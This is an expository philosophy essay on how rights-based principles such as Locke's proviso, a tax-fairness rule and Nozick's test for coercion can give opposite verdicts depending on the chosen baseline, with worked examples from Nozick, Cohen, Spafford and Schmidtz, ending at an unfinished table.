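# Can Fixed Rights-Based Principles Give Opposite Verdicts Under Different Baselines?

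## How a rights-based method gets from principles to a verdict

A rights-based method judges an act or an institution by asking whether it respects the rights of the people it affects. The method starts with general principles, such as "do not take what belongs to someone else" or "leave no one worse off", and ends in a verdict that the act is permitted, forbidden or required. Much political philosophy about property and large parts of constitutional law work this way. Part of the method's appeal is that the principles stay fixed while the cases vary, so two people who accept the same principles should be able to settle a disagreement by examining the case more closely.

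That hope is hard to fulfill when a principle uses a phrase like "worse off", because a person is worse off only in comparison with some other situation, called the baseline. The baseline might be the situation she was in yesterday, or the one she would be in today if the act had never happened. When these differ, two people can agree on the wording of the principle and on everything that happened, and still reach opposite verdicts because they are using different baselines. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether this dependence on the baseline is a defect in rights-based reasoning, a harmless feature of it, or a gap that better principles could close.

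### Rights, claims and liberties

Rights affect a verdict by limiting what people may do to bring about good results. Brink (2023), in *Two Conceptions of Rights*, takes the two standard images of this limit from Robert Nozick and Ronald Dworkin. Nozick, a libertarian philosopher, treated rights as side-constraints. On this view, promoting the good is a reason to act, but violating someone's rights is wrong even when it would do some good. Dworkin, a philosopher of law, described rights as trumps over majority preference and collective goals. For example, a surgeon who killed one patient to save two others would bring about a better total outcome, but the first patient's right not to be killed forbids it.

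The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) separated several relations that the word "right" covers. A claim is a right that someone else act or refrain from acting. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005), an employee has a claim to her wages because her employer owes her a duty to pay them. A liberty (a "privilege" in the encyclopedia) is only the absence of a duty not to act. Someone who sees a shell on a beach is at liberty to pick it up, but nobody owes her the shell. If a faster walker gets there first, she ends up with less than she would have had, but she has no complaint because the walker breached no duty to her. Causing someone a loss therefore violates her rights only if she had a claim against that kind of loss.

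Anyone who knew all the claims and liberties concerning physical actions would know whether each possible physical action was permitted, required or forbidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy correctly draws this consequence from Hohfeld's scheme, but nobody has the complete list. People have a short list of general rights, such as freedom of speech, privacy and a fair trial. Brink calls these "large print" rights and points out that they collide, so they cannot all be conclusive. He treats them as contributory, meaning that they are weighty reasons which usually decide a case but are sometimes outweighed. A right that already included all its exceptions would be what he calls resultant. It would be the verdict itself, with so many qualifications that it would be of little use in debate. Arguments from rights mostly start with the large print, so they need something else to reach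 a verdict.

Libertarian theories supply many of the disputed cases. Vallentyne's *Left-Libertarianism* (2012) defines them as theories committed to full self-ownership and to certain moral powers to acquire property in unowned things. Self-ownership is the thesis that each person has the same rights over her own body and powers that an owner has over a thing. The concept is disputed, in part over whether it has a definite content at all. Appropriation is the act of coming to own something that nobody owned, such as unclaimed land. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on libertarianism, virtually all libertarians accept some limit on appropriation. One such limit is the Lockean proviso, which requires the appropriator to leave "enough and as good" for others.

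### What goes into a verdict

One of Brink's cases illustrates how the method works. Two people are hunting in a remote area when one of them accidentally shoots himself. The only phone within miles is in an unoccupied cabin, so his companion goes in without permission and calls for medical help. Brink concludes that the trespass is justified, but that the hunters still owe the owner an explanation, an apology, and compensation if they damaged anything.

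The principles here are the owner's property right, the wounded man's right to life, and a duty to make good any damage. Reaching a verdict also requires an empirical premise, a factual claim that connects the principles to the case. Here, the premise is that the cabin phone is the only way to get help in time. If the companion had a working phone, the trespass would be wrong under the same principles. The method also requires interpreting the principles. For example, "damage" could mean only broken things, or it could include the owner's discovery that strangers have been through her rooms.

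The baseline is harder to see, because every plausible baseline gives the same answer in the original case. But if the companion had broken the door to get in and a storm had flattened the cabin the next night, neither of which happens in Brink's case, whether the hunters owed the owner for the door would depend on the baseline. She would have lost a door through their act compared with the cabin as it stood before they arrived, but nothing compared with her position at the end of the week had they stayed at home, since the storm would have destroyed the door anyway. Both comparisons are accurate and use the same facts, and "make good any damage" does not settle which one to use.

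So a verdict is a function of four inputs:

verdict = f(principles, baseline, empirical premises, reading of the words)

If the first input is fixed, the other three can still vary. People usually notice when someone disputes a fact or the meaning of a word. But they often adopt a baseline without noticing when they describe the case, before the argument starts.

### Schelling's tax example

The clearest demonstration comes from tax policy. It concerns fairness, and nobody in it has a right to a tax deduction, but it is useful here because its principle is simple enough to write as an inequality.

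The economist Thomas Schelling published this example in 1981, in an essay since reprinted as *Economic Reasoning and the Ethics of Policy* (2009). Matt Zwolinski retells the classroom version in *Helping the Poor Is Not Intuitive*, on Bleeding Heart Libertarians. Schelling told his students that the tax code allowed an exemption for each child, and asked whether the exemption should be larger for the rich than for the poor. Almost all of them said no. He then pointed out that the code could have treated a two-child family as the standard case and added a surcharge for households with fewer children. He asked whether the childless poor should pay as large a surcharge as the childless rich, and the students again said no.

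Let D be the tax that a childless household pays minus the tax that a household with children pays, at the same income. If the childless household is the standard, D is a deduction for having children, and "favour the poor" requires

D(rich) ≤ D(poor).

If the household with children is the standard, the same D is a surcharge for having none, and "favour the poor" requires

D(rich) > D(poor).

No pair of numbers satisfies both. The following tax bills, from an experiment in McCaffery and Baron's *Framing and Taxation* (2003), illustrate the conflict.

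| Household income | Tax with children | Tax without children | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | $3,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| $100,000 | $30,000 | $36,000 | $6,000 |

Each household owes the same tax whether this schedule is described as a deduction for parents or a surcharge on the childless. Rich parents save six times as much as poor parents from the deduction, and the childless rich pay six times the surcharge that the childless poor pay.

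One could argue in the students' defence that they answered two different questions. When asked about a deduction, they may have held the childless household's bill fixed, so that a bigger D for the rich makes rich parents better off, and when asked about a surcharge, they may have held the parents' bill fixed, so that a bigger D for the rich makes the childless rich worse off. If this fully explained the reversal, it should disappear once people could see all the bills.

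McCaffery and Baron tested something close to this. They showed 49 people a series of tax schedules on the web and asked whether the allocation between high and low incomes was right. Each schedule appeared once as a bonus and once as a surcharge, with identical final taxes. For one-earner couples with and without children, 19 people judged the bonuses too generous to the rich and the surcharges too hard on the poor, while 1 person showed the opposite pattern. For two-earner couples the count was 13 to 1. The direction is clear, but well over half of the small, self-selected sample did not fully reverse their judgments. An earlier questionnaire by Stefan Traub, with 219 employees of German firms, found no such effect.

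The largest of these tests, *All's fair in taxation* (Kuehnhanss and Heyndels, 2018), surveyed 608 local politicians in Flanders, who vote on real budgets. Each politician saw one of two wordings. One asked how much more a couple with a first child should receive per month than a couple without children, and the other asked how much less the childless couple should receive. According to FREE Policy Briefs' *When Fair Isn't Fair*, politicians who saw the "more" wording gave an average premium for the child of €330 to a couple with a net monthly income of €2,000 and €132 to a couple on €6,000. Under the "less" wording, the richer couple received the larger premium, €368 compared with €178 for the poorer couple. The survey did not show respondents the final bills, so the "two different questions" defence is stronger here than against the smaller American experiment. A second scenario, about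 car taxes and an environmental certificate, produced a weaker effect. The premium rose steeply with the price of the car under the tax wording but stayed roughly flat under the subsidy wording.

The reversal itself is better established than its interpretation. Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist whose account Zwolinski quotes, concluded that there is no underlying preference for the framing to distort, and that "our moral intuitions are about descriptions, not about substance". McCaffery and Baron draw a less drastic conclusion. They think people hold several attractive norms, such as "help children" and "expect the rich to pay more", and apply whichever one the wording brings to mind. On their account, a person could in principle rank the norms.

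Another option is to apply "favour the poor" to whole tax bills, requiring every poor household to pay less than every rich one. The rule then needs no standard household, and the schedule in the table passes however it is described. But countless other schedules also pass, including one with D at $2,000 for the poor and $3,000 for the rich, so the rewritten rule is consistent but no longer answers Schelling's question.

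### Fact-dependence, uncertainty, indeterminacy and contradiction

People who say a set of principles "can give any answer" may be objecting to different problems, some of which are not the fault of the principles.

Verdicts ought to change when the facts change. This is fact-dependence, and a principle without it would be useless. Legal Theory Lexicon's *Indeterminacy* (2004) describes a man named Ben who spends a Sunday afternoon on a California beach, reading and talking politics with friends. No legal argument could show that he has violated the Sherman Antitrust Act, the American statute that makes it a felony to monopolise a trade. If he also conspires with a competitor while on the beach, he may well be guilty. The difference suggests that the statute limits which verdicts are possible, because if it allowed any verdict, a prosecutor would not need the conspiracy to convict him.

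Uncertainty concerns what people know. Suppose Ben did talk to a competitor, and nobody can establish what they said. The statute may give a definite verdict for each thing they could have said, but the prosecutor still doesn't know which verdict is correct. She needs better evidence rather than a redrafted statute.

A case is indeterminate when the principles do not fix a single verdict even after all the facts are known. More precisely, a case is determinate if the principles allow exactly one of its possible outcomes, and underdetermined if they exclude some outcomes but allow more than one. If they exclude none, the principles are indeterminate in the strongest sense for that case. The thesis of radical indeterminacy is that this is true of every case, so the principles can support any verdict.

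Brink's view of rights gives an example of underdetermination. He holds that a right gives way when respecting it would have bad enough consequences. On his view, a surgeon may not kill one person to save two, but killing one to save a very large number might be permissible. Brink doubts that there must be a precise number at which the right lapses, any more than there must be a grain of sand at which a pile becomes a heap. The principle may leave the verdict open for some numbers in between.

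Principles contradict each other when together they rule out every option, leaving the allowed set empty. The cabin owner's property right and the wounded hunter's right to life conflict, but if both are contributory, as Brink holds, one can outweigh the other and so produce a verdict. They would contradict each other only if both were final.

Indeterminacy and contradiction are faults in the principles, but fact-dependence and uncertainty are not. Which fault "favour the poor" has depends on how one reads the rule. If it leaves the standard household unspecified, it is indeterminate, and specifying one completes it. If it applies under every accurate description of the tax code, it is contradictory, because it requires both inequalities at once. Any principle with a missing baseline can be read in either way. Critics of rights-based reasoning tend to read such principles as contradictory,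 while its defenders tend to read them as indeterminate.

The most prominent advocates of radical indeterminacy belonged to Critical Legal Studies, a loose movement of American legal scholars in the 1980s. Ben's afternoon is enough to refute radical indeterminacy as a claim about every possible case. *On the Indeterminacy Crisis* (Solum 2008, first printed in 1987) calls the strong thesis demonstrably false and accepts several weaker ones. A weaker but still significant thesis, set out in the Legal Theory Lexicon, is that the law underdetermines most of the cases that people litigate. This is to be expected because when the law gives a clear answer, both sides can usually foresee it and settle to save the expense. The cases that reach a courtroom are therefore a skewed sample of all the cases the law covers, although some clear ones get there because a litigant is overconfident or the facts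 are disputed. Philosophers' examples are skewed in a similar way, since a theft that every baseline condemns gives them little to write about.

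## Property: worse off compared with what?

The English philosopher John Locke (1632–1704) held that a person comes to own part of the unowned world by mixing his labour with it, provided he leaves "enough and as good" for others. In one of his examples, a man takes a long drink from a river, and nobody can complain because a whole river of the same water remains. The socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen (1986), in *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality*, adds that the others would have been no better off even if the man had given them the water he drank, because they did not need it. Like the hunters' cabin, the river is an easy case, because the answer is the same whether we compare the others' position with the moment before he drank or with a world in which he was never born.

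Once land runs out, the comparisons give different verdicts. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, puts the problem in Hohfeld's terms. While nobody owns a field, everyone is at liberty to use it. When someone appropriates it, everyone else loses that liberty. This need not make them worse off, since someone who takes a grain of sand from Coney Island leaves plenty for others. But for scarce things Nozick considers an argument that seems to rule out property altogether. Z is the first person to find too little left to appropriate. Y, who took the last piece, worsened Z's position, so Locke's condition forbids Y's appropriation. But then X, who took the piece before that, left Y with nothing he could permissibly take, so the condition forbids X's appropriation too, and so on back to A, who took the first piece. On this argument, if there is not enough and as good left today, nobody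 ever acquired a permanent property right.

Nozick stops the regress by distinguishing two losses. Z has lost the chance to appropriate something, and he may also have lost the free use of things he previously used. Only the loss of use counts under Nozick's proviso, and the appropriator can make up for it with some other benefit. So an appropriation violates the proviso if people who can no longer freely use the thing are worse off on balance. Nozick says it is arguable that nobody could complain once this condition is met, but concedes that this would be clearer if the lost chance to appropriate also counted.

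"Worsens" still needs a comparison, as Nozick acknowledges when he asks: "Lockean appropriation makes people no worse off than they would be how?" He says that fixing the baseline needs more investigation than he can give it. He would like an estimate of how much income comes from land and raw materials, to see how much room theories of appropriation have to differ. *The Lockean Proviso* (1982), an article arguing that the proviso conflicts with the rest of Nozick's theory, calls him vague here and complains that he never explains how such an estimate bears on the baseline. Four pages later, Nozick writes as if the matter were settled, saying the baseline is so low compared with what a society with private property produces that only a catastrophe, or something like a desert island, could raise the question of a violation. Cohen asks how this confidence fits with the earlier doubt, and it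 is hard to see how it does.

### The world in which nobody owns anything

On the usual reading, Nozick compares people's present position with a world in which nobody had ever appropriated anything, so the baseline for a person with no property today is living off open land. Nozick lists several advantages of private property. It puts resources in the hands of people who use them productively, lets someone with a new idea try it without first persuading a committee, and gives owners a reason to save things for future buyers. He uses these advantages only to argue that people who own nothing have gained more than they lost, not to make a utilitarian case for property. Whether markets keep the poorest above the baseline is an empirical question.

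Even this low baseline restricts some owners. In Nozick's examples, someone who takes the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes, and neither may someone whose water hole is the only one left after the others dry up. The owner of the only island in an area may not order a castaway back into the sea. But a researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals may refuse to sell it except on his own terms, because patients can still get the chemicals and would have had no drug without him.

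The baseline leads to a stranger conclusion in a case close to Brink's. Natural Rights Libertarian, a website that defends Nozick, discusses a stranded hiker who will die unless he breaks into a deserted cabin. Without private property the cabin might never have existed, so compared with a world without property, the owner who keeps him out has not made him worse off. The site avoids this conclusion by appealing to an equal right of self-preservation, which it finds in Locke, and remarks that such cases then no longer need hypothetical baselines. This allows the hiker to enter, but it does so by adding a second principle to the proviso and leaves the baseline unchanged.

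In *The Institution of Property*, David Schmidtz gives the most determined defence of the comparison with open land. Many philosophers had argued that nobody could satisfy Locke's condition when taking land. As Judith Thomson put it, there are only finitely many things in the world, so every taking leaves less for others. Schmidtz answers that taking land reduces what others can appropriate but increases what they can own, because owners make things and trade them. He thinks latecomers benefit far more from this than the first settlers did.

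Schmidtz also denies that open land stays as it was. On some Pacific reefs, fishermen began pouring bleach into the water, which suffocates the fish so that they float to the surface, but also kills the coral. A fisherman who holds back does not save the reef for his children, because someone else will destroy it anyway. So when someone objects that an appropriation fails to leave enough and as good, Schmidtz asks "compared to what?" The objector could mean the commons as it was, as it is, or as it will be. If the comparison is with the commons as it will be, Locke's condition can require people to appropriate a scarce resource, even though it had seemed to forbid them from doing so.

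So "a world in which nobody owns anything" is more than one baseline, since its value depends on the date. The reef example supports a right to exclude bleach-fishers, but it does not show who should hold that right, because a fishing cooperative would also be better than an unregulated reef. Schmidtz says that whether individuals or a group claim the reef is secondary, and that his essay does not settle which mix of public and private property is best.

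### The peanut farm

On Jesse Spafford's version of the proviso, in *Social Anarchism* (2023), an appropriation must leave no one worse off than in the closest possible world in which the appropriator never existed. One of his cases distinguishes this from Nozick's version. A farmer appropriates an unowned field and grows peanuts on it. His neighbour used to enjoy the field and is allergic to peanuts, so this farm makes her worse off, although she gains a great deal from other people's farms. The invented figures below put her position on a single scale of welfare. The last row is for people who think everyone should have an equal share of natural resources.

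| Baseline | Her welfare there | Her welfare with the peanut farm | Verdict on the farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody owns anything | 10 | 40 | Permitted |
| The farmer never existed | 42 | 40 | Forbidden |
| Everyone has an equal share | 55 | 40 | Forbidden |

Nozick may not belong in the top row. He discusses the benefits of property as a whole system, but when he states the proviso he writes about a particular thing and the people who may no longer use it. Cohen takes him to be asking how those people would have fared if that thing had remained in general use. If this one field had stayed open and everyone else's property were unchanged, the neighbour would presumably be near 42, since the farmer affects her mainly through the field. On Cohen's reading, Nozick's proviso forbids the farm as well, unless the farmer gives her compensation worth about 2.

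### Cohen's two farmers

Cohen thinks Nozick leaves out too many of the things that could have happened instead. He imagines two people, A and B, who live off land that both are free to use. A gets m bushels of wheat and B gets n. Then A appropriates so much of the land that B can no longer live off the rest, and B has to accept A's offer of a job that pays n + p bushels. A organises the work well, output rises, and A keeps m + q, where q is greater than p. The table uses Cohen's letters and invented numbers, with m and n both set at 10.

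| What happens to the land | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| A appropriates it | m + q = 16 | n + p = 11 |
| It stays open to both | m = 10 | n = 10 |
| B appropriates it and organises as well as A | m + p = 11 | n + q = 16 |
| B appropriates it and organises better than A | m + q + r = 18 | n + p + s = 14 |
| B appropriates it and cannot organise | m = 10 | n = 10 |

Nozick compares B's position after A appropriates the land with what it would have been had the land stayed open. B has 11 bushels instead of 10, so the appropriation is permissible. (Cohen sets aside that B now has a boss, though he finds it odd that libertarians care so little about this.) But if B organises as well as A, he would have had 16 bushels by appropriating the land first. He may have held back out of consideration for A, in which case A profits from being more ruthless. If B is the better organiser, both would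 have been better off with B in charge, yet A may still keep him off the land. A's title is also good if only B can organise anything and A pays him the same 11 bushels to design the division of labour, then keeps the rest.

So far Cohen has changed only the baseline, by adding B's own appropriation to the situations used for comparison. The principle is still that nobody may end up worse off.

Nozick can reply that he deliberately excluded the lost chance to appropriate, which is what B is complaining about. He excluded it because of the regress from Z back to A. But Cohen points out that a duty to compensate people for the lost chance would also stop the regress, so the regress alone does not justify leaving B's complaint out. Nozick is left with his judgement that B lost nothing he ever had. Some people will find that persuasive, but it favours whoever arrives first.

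If B cannot organise, he would have gained nothing by appropriating the land, so he cannot complain about a lost chance. Cohen then asks who had rights over the land to begin with. Under common ownership, as he uses the term, nobody owns the land and each may use it without interfering with the other. Under joint ownership, A and B own it together, and neither may take any of it without the other's agreement. One joint owner of a house cannot section off a third of it against the other's will, even if the part he leaves is worth more than the other's share was before. As a joint owner, B could refuse A's 11 bushels and hold out for a better offer, even though 11 is more than he has now.

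Joint ownership is a new principle. It gives B a claim over the land before anyone has appropriated anything, whereas the proviso alone gave him only a liberty to use it. Nozick anticipated this move and objected that believers in joint ownership also need a theory, one that explains why the people living in a region have rights over its minerals that people elsewhere lack. Cohen replies that Nozick must assume that the world starts out unowned and open to appropriation, but neither states nor argues for this. In an earlier paper, *Nozick on Appropriation*, Cohen asks why turning land into private property was not a theft of what people should have held in common.

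Both demands are fair. So one can describe a world without property without saying who is entitled to what, but one can't justify using it as the baseline without saying something about who had rights at the start. Cohen finds the same assumption in what Nozick says about consent. Nozick would object to taxing a man against his will to pay for his health insurance, even if the man benefits. Yet Nozick lets A appropriate the land against B's will as long as B is not made worse off. He can say that the tax violates a property right and the appropriation doesn't, but only by relying on the theory of property that the example was supposed to test.

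### A baseline that forbids everything

If B's appropriation counts as an alternative, it is hard to see why a socialist scheme run by A and B together, or an equal division of the land, should not count too. Cohen would exclude a few alternatives, such as a society in which everyone is the slave of the tallest person. He concludes that if the rest are included, a "defensibly strong" proviso will almost certainly condemn every economic system, capitalist or not.

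The reason is simple to state formally. Let w(i, x) be the welfare of person i under arrangement x, and let each person's baseline be the best she could do under any feasible arrangement:

baseline(i) = the largest value of w(i, x) over all feasible x.

An arrangement then passes only if it gives every person her own maximum. If two people's best arrangements differ, any arrangement leaves at least one of them below the baseline. The peanut farm illustrates this once we invent figures for the farmer too.

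| Arrangement | Neighbour | Farmer | Who could do better elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody owns anything | 10 | 10 | Both |
| The peanut farm | 40 | 70 | The neighbour, who could have 55 |
| Equal shares | 55 | 50 | The farmer, who could have 70 |

Compensation doesn't always help. In the wheat example where A and B are equally good organisers, either could have had 16 bushels by appropriating the land. Giving both of them 16 would take 32 bushels, but the total crop is 27 whoever appropriates the land.

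This baseline forbids both enclosing the land and leaving it alone, leaving no permitted option, though it might look like the most protective baseline because it gives every person the strongest possible complaint. Changing only the baseline has made the proviso contradict itself, in the sense that applied to "favour the poor".

Cohen concludes that we should stop testing economic systems in Locke's way. One alternative he considers is the political philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which compares the worst-off group under a system with whoever would be worst off under each alternative. Suppose Jack, Jill and Mary have 10, 8 and 6 under one system and 10, 5 and 9 under the only other feasible one. Both systems fail if we compare each person's position with their best alternative, because Mary could do better than she does under the first and Jill could do better than she does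 under the second. The difference principle selects the first system because its lowest figure is 6, compared with 5 in the second. It can select one because it allows Mary to be worse off than she might have been, which the proviso does not. Cohen has therefore replaced the proviso rather than found a better baseline for it.

### The world without the owner

Spafford's objection to Nozick starts from the idea that a proviso should justify particular appropriations. In *You Own Yourself and Nothing Else*, a later chapter of his book, he asks how the benefits of a whole property system could justify one person taking one field. A defender of Nozick might say that an act is justified if, together with other acts, it produces a situation no worse than the baseline. Surgery seems to fit this, since cutting open a patient's chest harms her but the operation as a whole saves her life.

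Suppose that during the operation a nurse embeds a small metal sphere in the patient's chest. The patient is still better off than she would have been without surgery, because she would have died. The defender's reasoning therefore implies that the nurse was justified, which is absurd. In Spafford's other example, a rude guest at a child's birthday party shoves cake into her face. The child is glad on balance that she had a party, but the guest was still wrong to do it. The mistake in both cases is to compare the outcome with a world in which none of the acts happened, so that the good done by the surgeon and the parents hides the harm done by the nurse and the guest.

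On this view the peanut farmer is like the nurse. His neighbour is 30 points better off than she would be on open land, but that is because of other people's farms, and he has made her 2 points worse off.

The best reply for Nozick uses Schmidtz's distinction between justifying a game and justifying a move within it. Schmidtz grants that a particular appropriation may look arbitrary, or worse, by itself, but holds that it is justified because the rules permit it and there are good reasons for having the rules. Hospitals can forbid nurses to embed spheres in people without making surgery work less well, but property would work less well if nobody were allowed to appropriate anything. If every farmer first had to prove that nobody would lose by his farm, there might be very few farms.

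This reply answers the sphere and cake examples, since the sphere and the cake contribute nothing to the surgery or the party. It works less well for the peanut farm, because the property system would survive without that one farm, and would also survive a rule that the farmer must compensate his neighbour for her 2 points. The reply also turns the proviso from a principle about acts into a principle about systems, and a system should presumably be compared with other systems. Nozick's defender then has to answer Cohen's question of why open land is the only other system that counts.

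Still, the sphere and cake examples do not show that the comparison should remove the person, because one could instead remove the act and imagine the same nurse doing her job properly. Spafford's separate argument for removing the person rests on responsibility. Suppose someone carries O into a doorway against her will and leaves her there. A fire starts, O declines to move, and H is injured because he cannot get out. A baseline of inaction implies that O is not responsible, since H would still have been injured if she had done nothing. But H would have escaped if O had never existed. Spafford thinks O is plainly responsible, and he also doubts that "inaction" has a definite meaning, since standing still is something a person does.

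Spafford's own baseline needs repair, though. Suppose wind blows sand into H's house, B clears it out, and a few days later B tips a bucket of sand back in. H is no worse off than if B had never existed, because the wind would have left sand there anyway, yet B has obviously wronged him. Spafford therefore imagines a world in which B never existed but everything B had previously done for or to H still happened. This gives the right answer, but the imagined world is odd. Spafford admits in a note that his comparison may no longer be easier to carry out than a comparison with B doing nothing.

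The choice between a baseline without the claim and one without the claimant matters most for people's own bodies. Most libertarians hold that people own themselves from the start. Spafford thinks people acquire their bodies by appropriating them, as they would anything else, so the proviso applies. Suppose P has not yet claimed her body and Q needs a kidney. Once P claims her body, Q may not take one of her kidneys. This leaves Q much worse off than if P existed without having made the claim, but no worse off than if P had never existed, since there would have been no kidney to take. Whether P can come to own her kidneys therefore depends on the baseline.

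Spafford's baseline does not give P everything that self-ownership usually includes. Suppose P is standing in the only entrance to Q's office, and Q will lose wages if he is late. P's right not to be pushed aside would cost Q money that he would have earned if P had never existed, so the baseline prevents P from acquiring a right against all contact. Spafford responds by weakening the right, so that P has a right against contact except where it produces a benefit for someone that does not come from touching her body and that the person making contact could not provide equally well without it. This revision changes what P acquires but keeps the same baseline and proviso.

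### Claims the owner might waive

Spafford concludes that people own themselves and practically nothing else. His baseline already rules out a great deal of property. No one may appropriate a beach if even one person liked it when it was free and gains nothing from its development. An owner who stops a fishpond from being emptied may benefit nearly everyone, but someone who only wanted fish for the next few weeks loses, so this appropriation is ruled out too. Some appropriations would still be permitted, as one of Spafford's examples shows.

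An explorer tries to appropriate a waterfall. A few days later a hiker arrives who would like to swim there every morning. She doesn't realise that her sunscreen would make the only drinking water in the area taste of soap for ever, and she would rather never swim than drink soapy water. Spafford compares worlds in which everyone respects the claims in question. If the hiker respects all of the explorer's claims, she never swims and her water stays clean. She is then better off than if the explorer had never existed, so on this comparison the appropriation is permissible.

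But owners can waive their claims. Suppose the explorer lets the hiker swim once and forbids every later swim. The hiker ends up with soapy water and a single swim, which is worse than swimming every day in a world without the explorer. *You Own Yourself and Nothing Else* therefore adds a second condition to the proviso, that no possible pattern of waiving may leave anyone worse off. The explorer fails this condition, and so does almost every other owner, because an owner could always waive all her claims except the ones that burden other people most.

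Spafford defends the second condition by arguing that appropriating and waiving are both powers to change what others may do, so if using one must leave nobody worse off, it would be arbitrary to exempt the other. That may be right, but it is an additional principle. The baseline is the same, but an owner must now also answer for anything she could do with her rights. The explorer fails to acquire the waterfall because of a permission she might give, even if she never gives it.

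Nozick deals with such cases more mildly. His proviso casts a "historical shadow" over property, so the owner of the last water hole keeps his title but may not use it to push others below their baseline. Similarly, the explorer could own the waterfall but lack the power to waive her claims one swim at a time. Spafford objects that anyone who restricts waiving must explain why an owner's consent is not enough to release other people from a duty to her. The objection has some force, but Nozick's proviso already restricts what owners may charge and whom they may turn away, and it is not obvious why waiving should be harder to restrict.

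The second condition would also make little difference with a lower baseline. If the peanut farmer let everyone except his neighbour walk across the field, her welfare might fall from 40 to 38. That is still far above the 10 she would have if nobody owned anything, so he would pass Nozick's test with or without the rule about waiving. The conclusion that practically nobody owns anything besides themselves requires both the nonexistence baseline and the rule about waiving.

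### Are equal shares a baseline?

Left-libertarians such as Hillel Steiner and Michael Otsuka accept self-ownership but hold that everyone has an equal claim on natural resources. Otsuka objects that Nozick would let one person take all the land, provided that she hires everyone else at a wage that leaves them no worse off (quoted in Mises Wire). *Enough and as Good* (Kogelmann 2018) presents the dispute between left- and right-libertarians as one over the meaning of Locke's phrase. Right-libertarians read it as placing little or no restriction on the first appropriation of resources, while left-libertarians read it as entitling each person to an equal share.

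Steiner reads Locke this way, but Cohen thinks he is mistaken. On Cohen's reading, Locke requires an appropriator to leave others as much as they had before, not just as much as he took. Suppose two people can both use ten acres, and one of them fences off five. He has left the other person as much as he took, so he has respected equal shares. But the other person could use all ten acres before and can now use only five, so the first has not left him as much as he had. Cohen admits that Locke says, in one paragraph, that others still had as much left as the appropriator had taken. He thinks this is a consequence of Locke's condition, not the condition itself.

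The peanut table's figure of 55 for equal shares is different in kind from its other figures. Estimating how the neighbour would fare if nobody owned anything, or if the farmer had never existed, requires knowledge of soil, crops and people's habits, but not of who is entitled to what. Nobody thinks the land would have been divided equally if the farmer had stayed away. An equal division is the comparison only because left-libertarians think she is owed an equal share. The dispute is therefore about more than what Locke's phrase means or which row of the table to use. A baseline that describes what would happen if everyone had what they are entitled to is called a moralised baseline.

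The neighbour's own complaint shows the difference. With the farm she has 40, and under equal shares she would have 55. If the farmer had never existed she would have 42, which still leaves her 13 short. Most of her shortfall therefore has nothing to do with him, and "you made me worse off" is the wrong description of it. She is saying that she never received her share. That is a claim about distribution, and someone can reject it without misapplying the proviso. So when Nozick permits the farm and Spafford's baseline forbids it, they have applied one principle with two baselines. When Nozick permits it and a left-libertarian forbids it, they disagree about a principle as well. (Left-libertarians also have to say what the shares are equal in, since equal acreage will not benefit everyone equally.)

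What counts as evidence against the equal share also depends on whether it is a principle or a means to something else. Kogelmann uses a formal model to compare how different readings of Locke's condition affect people's welfare, and argues that under plausible assumptions the right-libertarian reading serves the aims behind left-libertarianism better than the left-libertarian one does. If that is correct, it should trouble anyone who wants equal shares because of the welfare they produce. Someone who thinks the share is simply owed can accept the result and still support equal shares, just as an employee is still owed her wages even if the firm could invest them better.

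## Coercion and harm: the expected course of events or the rightful one

Left-libertarians state at the start that everyone has a claim to an equal share, so their moralised baseline is explicit. Arguments about coercion are harder to follow because words like "normal" and "expected" can mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen, and people slip from one meaning to the other.

Nearly every rights-based theory includes a rule against coercion. Some coercion is physical force, as when a guard locks a cell door. The disputed cases are mostly proposals, in which one person tells another what will happen if she does or doesn't do something. Nozick's 1969 essay *Coercion*, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, set out conditions for when a proposal is coercive. Roughly, P coerces Q into not doing something if P credibly tells her that doing it will bring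 a consequence that makes it less attractive, and she refrains partly to avoid that consequence.

These conditions do not yet separate a robber from a salesman. A robber says "your money or your life", and a company selling a life-saving drug could say much the same. Nozick separates them with a baseline. Let r be Q's position if she refuses and P does what he said he would, and let b be her position in the normal course of events. Then

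the proposal is a threat if r < b, and an offer if r ≥ b.

A robber is making a threat because people who refuse him get hurt, and people don't normally get hurt for keeping their money. A travel agent is making an offer because people who refuse to pay get no holiday, and people don't normally get holidays for free. On Nozick's account and most later ones, only threats coerce.

Nozick describes the baseline b as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", and each of these terms can refer either to what usually happens or to what ought to happen. We expect rain in November, and we also expect a borrower to repay a loan, even when we predict that he won't. A predictive baseline describes what would have happened in the usual course of events, and a moralised baseline describes what should have happened. In a robbery the two baselines agree, because people normally leave passers-by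 alone and also ought to.

### The slave, the addict and the drowning man

The two baselines give opposite verdicts on Nozick's best-known example. A slave-owner beats his slave every morning for reasons unconnected with anything the slave does. One day he says he will skip the next beating if and only if the slave performs some task. If the slave refuses, he gets the beating he would have got anyway, so the proposal is an offer on the predictive baseline. It is a threat on the moralised baseline, where nobody would beat him and he would not be a slave at all.

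The verdicts are reversed in the case of a drug supplier who normally sells an addict a dose for $20, but now says he will supply it only if the addict also does something unpleasant, such as beating someone up. On the predictive baseline, the proposal is a threat, because an addict who refuses goes without a dose he would normally have had. But if the supplier ought not to be selling drugs, refusing leaves the addict where he would be if everyone behaved properly, so the proposal is an offer on the moralised baseline. If a stranger proposed the same exchange, it would be an offer on either baseline.

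Suppose a man is drowning and someone in a passing boat demands money to pull him out. According to *Coercion* (2026), a course handout on Nozick's essay, the predictive verdict depends on what boaters there usually do. If they routinely rescue people for nothing, the demand is a threat, and if they routinely let people drown, it is an offer. This is an unattractive feature of the predictive baseline, because the more callous people are, the harder it becomes for any one person's demand to count as a threat.

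The moralised baseline avoids this, but its verdict depends on what the boater owes the drowning man. If everyone has a duty to perform easy rescues, the demand is a threat. On the libertarian view that *The deep error of political libertarianism* (Lowe, 2020) attributes to Nozick, all basic rights are negative. The boater then has a duty not to push anyone in but no basic duty to pull anyone out, so the demand is an offer.

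When the baselines diverge, Nozick uses the one the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer that nobody beat him, and Nozick supposes that the addict would prefer his usual dose at the usual price, so both have received threats.

| Proposal | Predictive baseline | Moralised baseline | Nozick's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
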